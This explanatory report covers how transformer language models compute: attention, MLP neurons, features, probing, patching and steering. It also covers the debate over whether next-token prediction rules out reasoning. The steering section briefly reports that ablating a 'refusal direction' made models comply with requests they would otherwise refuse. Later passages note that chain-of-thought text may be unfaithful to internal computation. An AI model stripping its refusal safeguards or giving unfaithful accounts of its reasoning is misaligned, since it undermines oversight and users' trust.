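# Beyond next-token prediction: how interacting features are claimed to produce reasoning in transformer models

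## What a transformer computes before it emits a token

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly all large language models in use today are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Developers first train a model on next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. They run the model on text and adjust it to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. They then train it further for conversation, instructions and problem-solving.

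Critics have long argued that a system built to guess the next word has no need to reason. Defenders reply that guessing well can require reasoning. Since 2020, researchers in interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, have examined models to find out. Much of their work describes models in terms of features, which represent properties such as "Texas" or "name of an aunt", and interactions between features, where the effect of one feature depends on which others the context has activated. This report examines the claim that such interactions can carry out steps of reasoning before the model emits a word. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the forward pass, the single run through all the model's layers that produces probabilities for the next token.

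### From text to vectors

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would first identify the state as Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

First, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually get their own token, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that other tokens are only pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version represents each one as a list of 1,600 numbers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. These lists, called token embeddings, are learned during training. Vaswani and colleagues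 added a vector encoding position to each embedding so that the model could use word order. They got nearly identical results with fixed sine and cosine patterns and with learned position vectors.

From here on each position in the prompt has a vector of its own, and the layers change it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total as the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written at that position. Within each layer an attention step comes first and an MLP step second (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron):

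x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

GPT-3 stacks 96 such layers. The residual stream carries information between them but does no computation itself. Whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later one unless some component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. In modern models, a normalisation step also rescales the vector before each attention or MLP step reads it.

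### Attention

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Without it, a transformer would have to predict the token after "Barack" from "Barack" alone, and Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model could at best learn which token tends to follow which.

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key at every position j up to and including i. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The head divides each of these scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score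 and divides by the total, turning any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The result for position i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Another matrix maps this sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream. Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all positions together as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. Their model had a residual stream of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of length 64.

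The paper divides the scores by √dₖ to keep them from growing with the size of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Without the division, vectors with many entries would produce very large scores, and the softmax would saturate, leaving almost no gradient for training. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so its weight is 0 and no position can draw on text that comes after it. One pass over a document therefore gives a prediction at every position without using later text, and the model can train on all of these predictions at once.

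On the Dallas prompt, an attention head at the last token, "is", might give most of its weight to "Dallas" and copy information from that position. By the middle layers, the vector there can hold whatever earlier layers have added, perhaps including the state, so the head may copy something other than the word itself. Elhage and colleagues analyse where a head attends and what it moves as two separate circuits.

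### MLP layers and the output

The MLP step works on one position at a time, with the same weights at each. In the 2017 design it has two matrices with a simple cut-off between them:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first matrix maps the stream's 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units, called neurons. ReLU, the function max(0, ·), replaces every negative value with zero, and the second matrix maps the result back to 512 numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as comparing the stream with an input pattern, then adding an output vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. Other models use different functions in place of ReLU, but the function is always non-linear.

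After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Austin", "Dallas" and "the", with logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to about 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. To write a longer text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

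In training, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If "Austin" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If "Dallas" were correct, it would be 2.17. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. When "Austin" is correct, the slopes are about −0.16 for "Austin", 0.11 for "Dallas" and 0.04 for the third token. A training step propagates these slopes backwards through every matrix that contributed and adjusts the matrices to raise the logit of "Austin" and lower the other two. Training averages the loss across all positions in a text.

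The loss depends only on the probabilities. A model that has memorised a link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" has the same loss, 0.17, as a model that first works out "Texas", if both give "Austin" a probability of 0.84. The two would differ on other prompts, where the memorised link is missing, so training would favour the second model to some degree. That degree has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the loss formula.

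### Features and how they interact

The vectors in the residual stream are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and single entries rarely mean anything to a human reader. Researchers therefore look for directions. In the standard picture, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out formally, an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + f₃(x)w₃ + …

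Each wᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, and each fᵢ(x) is a number measuring how strongly the corresponding property is present in input x. A feature is such a direction together with the property it stands for. If w₁ stands for "Texas" and w₂ for "capital city", an activation of 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ represents "Texas" strongly and "capital city" weakly. When the directions are perpendicular, a dot product with w₁ recovers the strength of "Texas" exactly. The directions are usually not quite perpendicular because models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

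It is still an open question how far features can be described as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features that networks use are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which a single direction cannot capture. The weak version is true of many features, which also makes it hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear feature has a definite meaning only if researchers specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. This is a sensible standard, but much of the literature does not meet it.

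Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Much of a transformer only adds effects together, which produces no interaction. The final logits, for example, are the sum of direct contributions from every head and every MLP layer. Interactions arise in two main places.

One place where features interact is the attention score. The query is a linear function of the vector at position i and the key is a linear function of the vector at position j, so their dot product multiplies features at one position by features at the other. Suppose the vector at "is" contains a feature "a state is needed here" with strength a, and the vector at "Dallas" contains a feature "belongs to a US state" with strength b. The pair then contributes a·b·m to the score, where m is a number fixed by the head's weights. With m = 4 after scaling, the contribution is 4 if both features have strength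 1, and 0 if either is absent. The softmax then makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others, because the weights must sum to 1. If nine other positions score 0, a position that scores 4 gets about 86 per cent of the attention, compared with 10 per cent without the match.

The other source is the non-linear function in the MLP. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(Texas + capital − 1), where each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent:

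| Texas | capital | Sum minus 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron fires only when "Texas" and "capital" are both on, and its output vector could then raise the logit of "Austin". Adding separate effects for the two features cannot reproduce the last column of the table. If the features contributed independently, turning "Texas" on would change the output by the same amount whether or not "capital" was on. In the table, it changes the output by 0 when "capital" is off and by 1 when "capital" is on.

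This neuron is a toy example that nobody has found in a model. It works as an AND only because its inputs are 0 or 1. With "Texas" at strength 2 and "capital" at 0, it would still fire. The formula comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron for each pair would be impractical. The paper proves that a single layer can compute all the pairwise ANDs with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, provided that only a few features are active on any one input. Each neuron serves many pairs, and the errors are averaged out. Even randomly initialised layers do this if they are wide enough. The proofs concern yes-or-no features and very large networks, so they show that interactions on this scale are feasible in principle but leave open what trained models do.

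Normalisation also couples features slightly, because it divides the whole vector by a quantity that depends on every entry. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, and most work treats the divisor as a constant.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To probe for sentiment, a researcher collects the activations for many positive and negative sentences, fits a direction that separates the two groups, and measures accuracy on held-out sentences. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but it can also mean that the probe has learned the task itself, for example by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which the researcher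 assigns labels to word types at random. A probe that also does well on this task is mostly memorising. A low score doesn't rule the property out, because a linear probe can miss information that is present in the activations. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two rarely active features share one dimension, with opposite signs. The best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

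The logit lens applies a model's own unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a provisional list of next tokens. It needs no training. *interpreting GPT* introduced the method with GPT-2, running it on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the middle layers gave "oreceptor" and the later ones gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was "million" at first and a comma in the final layers, where the text had "billion". The earliest layers generally gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the guesses improved with depth. The post warns that activations may hold other information that no list of tokens reveals. The method also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible output for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and suggests the cause is representational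 drift, in which different layers may encode the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned translation at each layer.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs a clean prompt, such as the one about Dallas, and a corrupted prompt that differs in a controlled way, such as replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" so that the answer becomes "Sacramento". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the original answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. A common measure is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. If the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento"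 is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after a clean activation is copied into the corrupted run, the patch has recovered 6 of 8 points, or 75 per cent.

The toy neuron shows why the direction of patching matters. If both inputs are 1 in the original run, setting either one to 0 makes the output collapse, which shows that each input is necessary. If both are 0, restoring only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the effect patching measures for one component also contains interaction effects, which depend on the state of the others. The paper reports that, in a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the name of its indirect object, components whose importance depends on other components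 either disappeared from the results or looked more important than they were. This is a problem for research on interacting features, because patching is the standard tool and is least reliable where components interact.

Steering and ablation edit the activation directly. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction u to the residual stream h, giving h + αu. Ablation removes the component along u, giving h − (h·u)u when u has length 1. Ferrando and colleagues report work in which subtracting a sentiment direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment, and other work in which projecting out a single "refusal direction" led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. Ablation can also target a whole head or layer, by replacing its output with zeros, with an average over many prompts, or with its output on a different prompt. Zeros, the crudest choice,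 can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, so a drop in performance may reflect the strangeness of the state more than the loss of the feature. Strong steering has the same weakness. If a large push along a direction changes the output, the direction can drive the behaviour, but the model may not ordinarily rely on it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

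A probe is a classifier separate from the model. It finds a direction that it can use for its own predictions, but the model's later layers may not respond to that direction at all. In an intervention, the researcher alters part of the model's computation and lets the model's own layers do the rest, so a change in the output means that something downstream depended on the altered part.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, trained to predict strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must identify the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could recover nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions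 did not lower accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Patching also pointed to the second layer's attention, because restoring the state just before it recovered nothing and restoring the state just after it recovered everything.

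Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys and found that the decodable directions help compute where the head attends, so depth is used, even though the model can produce its output without them. They also note that the task only requires retrieving a single matching token, so it may favour one decisive attention link more than a task that combines several facts would.

Other studies also find gaps between what probes can decode and what affects a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that tells true statements from false ones in a language model. Removing features chosen with the help of their activation statistics changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction did so about a third as often. In vision transformers trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice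 Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the answer when patched, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily decode the count from the same objects' positions, but patching there had no effect.

Each tool can mislead on its own, so agreement among several is stronger evidence than a striking result from one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to examples not used to find the circuit. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the first, the activations carry some information about the property. At the second, which successful probes reach, a decoder can recover the property accurately.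 The third requires identifying the feature's actual direction, and the fourth requires replacing the activations with a reconstruction without disturbing the model's behaviour. The fifth requires that an intervention on the feature change behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires that the account of the features correctly predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

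## The dispute over "just predicting the next token", 2020 to 2026

The sceptical view of language models took shape in two papers from 2020 and 2021, before most of the research on what happens inside large models. The leading systems then were GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote both papers and still defends the view.

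### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and that window is not part of the text. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Its data contains expressions but no intents, so they argue that it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, and that more text of the same kind would not help.

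Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands but is good at statistics, and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it, O can only send the kind of praise B sent after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with actual sticks and bears. Bender and Koller typed a version of the bear message into GPT-2, which returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

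They make the same point by imagining a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program's inputs and outputs. They write that asking it to run a program would be unfair, because the code alone contains no information about how to execute it.

Bender and Koller's argument concerns the link between words and things. A system without that link could still draw inferences. For example, it could infer "this is a dax" from "all blickets are daxes" and "this is a blicket" without knowing what either word refers to. So Bender and Koller could be right about meaning without settling whether models reason internally.

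They come closer to that question when they answer the objection that O might keep up the act indefinitely without learning meaning. They reply that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This overlooks a third option, learning general procedures over forms. For example, O might need to answer 10 questions about the state each city is in, for 1,000 American cities across 50 states. Memorising every answer separately takes 10,000 links from city and question to answer. Working out the state first takes 1,500 links, with 1,000 from city to state and 500 from state and question to answer. The second method uses only text, and it also answers questions that never appeared in the data.

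Experiments can test whether models find such procedures, and the 2019 evidence that Bender and Koller cite was discouraging. Niven and Kao found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but fell to chance after they added examples that negated one part of the originals, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that when BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, it relied heavily on shared words. That rule fails on pairs such as "The judge was helped by the actor" and "The judge helped the actor", and BERT scored well below chance on a dataset built from such cases.

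The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training data. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that the output involves chance. The phrase appears in an explanation of why people find meaning in generated text. Readers habitually build a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer.

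Bender has kept this position in recent work. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a November 2025 lecture in which Bender said that correct output from a language model is "just by chance" and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a model's replies depend on the question and the toy's do not. A more defensible reading is that nothing in string prediction ties the output to the truth. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender said that language models only manipulate form. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) quoted Bender in November 2026 as still denying that there is any mind behind the text.

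The most careful recent statement of the case against claims that models can reason is in a footnote to Bender's (2026) encyclopedia article in *Artificial Intelligence*. Bender writes that these claims rest on scores from finite tests and have no support without a theory of how the system produces its better-than-chance results. Bender's alternative hypothesis is that the system models the distribution of word forms, people use it to output likely next words, and testers interpret the results as reasoning.

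### Three meanings of one phrase

"Next-token predictor" can refer to a model's pretraining objective, to the way it produces output, or to the mechanism inside it.

Pretraining teaches all GPT-type large language models to predict the next token in existing text. This objective influences what a model learns, and researchers have found planning tasks on which next-token training fails. But it scores only the model's probabilities, so a memorised link can do as well as a two-step inference on the Dallas prompt.

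The output procedure is the loop that picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. It places very little restriction on what the text can be, because the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a perfect logician's essay also factors into next-token probabilities, so a model could in principle generate the essay one token at a time. The procedure does limit the computation for each token, because the model makes a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers, and a long calculation may not fit into that pass.

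The mechanism is what the layers do between receiving the prompt and returning the probabilities. It might be a table of phrases, a set of rough associations, a general algorithm or a mixture of these. "Just predicting the next token" conflicts with "reasoning" only as a claim about the mechanism, and only if it means that the model gets its probabilities from surface statistics without intermediate steps.

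Many arguments draw conclusions about a model's mechanism from its training objective or output procedure. For example, *The AI reasoning myth*, a newspaper opinion piece by Lisikh, describes models as predicting one word after another from patterns in their training text, and concludes that there are "No rules, no logic" in them. Lisikh adds that the architecture does not implement logical inference. Nobody programmed a transformer to do so, but its layers can compute logical operations, as in the toy neuron that fires only when "Texas" and "capital" appear together. Researchers have to check whether training produces these operations.

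Bender and colleagues take a similar step in the parrot paper. They write that no intention to communicate lies behind generated text, and that it draws on no model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. They reason that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do this. This is some reason to doubt communicative intent, but it does not rule out a model of the world, which a system could build from text simply because it improves prediction.

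Bender's footnote has the same weakness. It describes the objective, which is to model the distribution of word forms, and the procedure, which is to output likely words repeatedly. Both descriptions are compatible with reasoning inside the model, so they are not a rival hypothesis until someone adds a claim about the mechanism. But Bender's demand for a theory of how models get their results is fair, and interpretability researchers are trying to meet it.

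Some of the disagreement comes from the parrot metaphor itself. The online essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the critique is refuted on some interpretations and valid on others, and that nobody defined it clearly. A later addition to the essay reports that Margaret Mitchell, one of the parrot paper's four authors, had distinguished AI systems from language models and said that AI systems are not stochastic parrots. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (February 2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio maintained that the parrot frame holds, and called agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, a "flock" of parrots. Salvaggio later reported stepping back from the parrot frame for such systems in *On Flocks*, published in Cybernetic Forests.

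### The argument from levels

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the sceptics in February 2026 with *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either, and a monk can even take a vow of celibacy. By the same reasoning, a model trained to predict the next token need not contain anything resembling the question "which token usually follows this one?"

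Alexander then corrects the comparison. Evolution is an outer process that designed the brain's learning algorithms, so its counterpart is the company that designs a model. The counterpart of next-token prediction is the learning that takes place within a lifetime. Here Alexander relies on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience according to which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. The corrected comparison has four levels:

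| Level | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimisation | Evolution selects for reproduction | Companies seek profit |
| Learning algorithm | Predict the next sensory input | Predict the next token |
| What learning produces | A world-model and ordinary thinking | According to Alexander, much the same |
| Physical basis | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns in activations and weights |

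On this account, people and models both learn by predicting, but the processes they learn are not merely prediction. As an example, Alexander cites an Anthropic study in which Claude predicted line breaks, a next-token task, by comparing positions along curved shapes in its activations.

The evolution example is enough to refute the inference from objective to mechanism, because it is a clear case of a system that does something other than represent its objective. This holds even if predictive coding is false. Alexander's stronger claim, that people and models are alike at every level, depends on predictive coding, and neuroscientists still debate how much of the brain's learning predictive coding explains.

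The argument is much weaker as support for reasoning. If an objective does not determine the mechanism, then next-token prediction neither guarantees a world-model nor rules one out. A model can also meet an objective by using a shortcut. After further training on labelled pairs of sentences to judge whether one followed from the other, BERT came to rely on the words they shared. Alexander writes that the inside of a model "probably" looks like a world-model, and later that the thought processes of people and AIs both look like normal thinking. His comparison with evolution does not establish either claim. The line-breaking study shows a structured computation, but measuring the length of a line is very different from solving a problem in several steps. Researchers still have to examine each mechanism to find out what it contains.

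### Kelly's case for a middle level

*Beyond Pattern Matching*, a philosophical paper by Kelly, reaches a related conclusion using three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level states what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level states what representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level states how hardware or neurons carry them out. A cash register and an abacus both add, for example, but they use different procedures. According to Kelly, "pattern matching" describes language models fairly well at the computational level but explains almost nothing about their algorithms. The training objective is a constraint that many different systems could satisfy. Kelly compares the phrase "pattern matching" to calling a river just gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the shape of the river's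 drainage system.

Unlike Alexander, Kelly does not infer that models think. Kelly grants that interpretability has found parts with clear functions, but says that listing the parts does not explain how the whole model works. Kelly also argues that accounts that treat models as something like minds have trouble explaining why performance drops when the surface features of a problem change. Kelly instead describes models as systems of "representational compression", in which training preserves patterns that recur across many texts but loses the links between each statement and its evidence. A model can therefore produce what looks like a citation without any connection to the work it names. For this reason, Kelly says that a model encodes patterns of reasoning without being in the position of a reasoner.

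Kelly's objection is about warrant, meaning what entitles someone to rely on a claim. A model might infer "Texas" from "Dallas" and then "Austin" from "Texas" without any link to an atlas or document that would justify either step, but its answer would still depend on two steps in sequence. Kelly's objection could therefore hold for every language model without refuting the claim that some of them carry out inferences before producing a word.

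### What reinforcement learning changes

Both sides often leave out the training that follows pretraining. Since the early 2020s, developers have added stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole responses and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward may come from human ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

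The two objectives are different mathematically. Pretraining minimises a loss over a fixed text x:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward R over responses y that the model itself generates:

J = E[R(y)], with y drawn from the model

The second formula does not compare the model's output with existing text. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and two of the model's four responses end in the correct answer, 408. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.5. In a simple version of the method, training raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses with weight 0.5 and lowers that of every token in the other two with the same weight. One correct response might compute 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, and the other might contain an irrelevant remark. Both get the full reward, and neither has to resemble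 anything a person has written.

This makes "next-token predictor" outdated as a description of the whole training objective. After pretraining alone, a probability of 0.84 for "Austin" is an estimate of how often that token would follow in text like the training data. After reinforcement learning, it also reflects which responses earned reward, though the model still emits one token at a time. Astral Codex Ten recounts an exchange in which the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed to the later stages of training, and commenters replied that these are extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Their reply is correct about how the model produces output but out of date about the training objective, and it does not by itself show how the model computes each token.

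Reinforcement learning also changes how far the octopus argument applies. Bender and Koller limited it to systems trained only to predict strings, and accepted that some other kinds of training could teach aspects of meaning. They also conceded that unit tests in Java code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could give a suitably equipped learner "partial grounding". A model whose reward depends on running its programs gets a lot of this information, though it is about programs rather than physical objects. The 2020 argument was not about systems with this training, so it is poor evidence about current models, and their success is poor evidence against it.

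Rewarding correct answers also does not determine how a model reaches them. A response that reaches 408 through a wrong step, or by recalling the product, gets the same reward as one that calculates it. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau describes how models learned through reinforcement learning to write intermediate text, which made their answers more accurate. This text, called the chain of thought, is visible and often informative, but Bau warns that it is another output of the network and that studies have found it not entirely faithful to the network's internal process.

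By late 2026 models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and critics had increasingly moved the argument away from ability. Salvaggio wrote that critics can discuss what models should not do without denying what they can do. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, write that the issue is what kind of working is happening and at whose cost, not whether the models work. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent, and they object to the terms "reasoning" and "chain of thought". They quote 1976 advice from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who has named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding.

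### Five tests of internal reasoning

McDermott's advice suggests a way to examine a model without first deciding whether to call it intelligent. Here "internal reasoning" means only that the model reaches an answer by working out an intermediate concept and using it. The term does not cover communicative intent, consciousness or warrant. In the Dallas example, where the intermediate concept is "Texas", a claim of internal reasoning has to pass five tests.

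1. The model represents the intermediate concept. "Texas" should be recoverable from the activations while the model processes the prompt, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is weak evidence by itself. "Dallas" might activate "Texas" by association in any sentence, including one about the city's weather, where the state plays no part.

2. Changing the concept changes the answer as predicted. If a researcher replaces "Texas" with "California" in the activations, the answer should become "Sacramento". A mere fall in the probability of "Austin" is not enough, because damage to almost any important part of the model could cause it. Persuasion has Bau drawing the same line between what information a network contains and what it uses.

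3. The concept arises before the answer. The model might retrieve "Austin" directly and then activate "Texas" because Austin is in Texas. Within one forward pass, "before" means in an earlier layer, and across a longer text it can mean at an earlier token. Written reasoning cannot settle the order, because a model may represent its answer before it writes out the steps that supposedly lead there. Kelly cites interpretability research that found such cases.

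4. The same mechanism serves different prompts. The components that take the model from a state to its capital should also work for Oakland and California, and "Texas" should be usable for other questions, such as who governs the state containing Dallas. The model still has to memorise that Austin is the capital of Texas. The test is whether it can combine that fact with others, or needs a separate link for every city and question, like the 10,000-entry table.

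5. Shortcuts are ruled out. "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur together in text, so a direct association could give the right answer while the two-step route contributed little. Researchers can block the suspected shortcut, or use prompts on which it gives the wrong answer, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT. A prompt could stipulate that Dallas is in Ohio, for example, in which case two-step inference leads to "Columbus" and the association still leads to "Austin". Both routes may operate at once, so the experiment has to measure how much each contributes to the answer.

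## Attention heads that work together to continue a pattern, 2021 to 2022

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a passage, the head raises the logit of "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021. The heads were an early example of a multi-step procedure that could be read from a transformer's weights. The models studied had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Leaving out the MLP layers was a drastic simplification, but it let the researchers write the computation as products of matrices.

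### Where a head attends and what it copies

Write W_Q, W_K and W_V for a head's query, key and value matrices, and W_O for its output matrix. These four matrices act only in pairs. Leaving out the division by √dₖ, the score that position i gives position j is

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ

and the vector that the head adds at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ

In an attention head, the QK circuit (W_QᵀW_K) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (W_O W_V) determines what it writes when it attends to a given position.

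In the first layer, each x is a token's embedding, so both circuits can be written in terms of tokens. With W_E as the embedding matrix and W_U as the unembedding matrix, the QK circuit becomes W_EᵀW_QᵀW_K W_E and the OV circuit becomes W_U W_O W_V W_E. Each is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 tokens. The QK table gives the score between the current token and any earlier token. The OV table gives how much an attended token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

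Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model of this kind contains only two sorts of knowledge: a table of which token tends to follow which, and a set of "skip-trigrams", patterns of three tokens in which the first can be far back in the text. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

Splitting each pattern between two tables causes errors. To learn both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", a head can attend from "in" and "at" to "keep", and raise the logits of "mind" and "bay" when it attends to "keep". Suppose "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.8, and the OV table's entries for "keep" are 3 for both "mind" and "bay". Both logits then rise by 2.4 after either word, so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The trained models often made such errors.

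### How heads in different layers compose

Heads in a second layer read a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. When a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, the two heads compose. They can do so in three ways:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output helps form the later head's query.
- In K-composition, it helps form the keys.
- In V-composition, it becomes part of the information that the later head moves.

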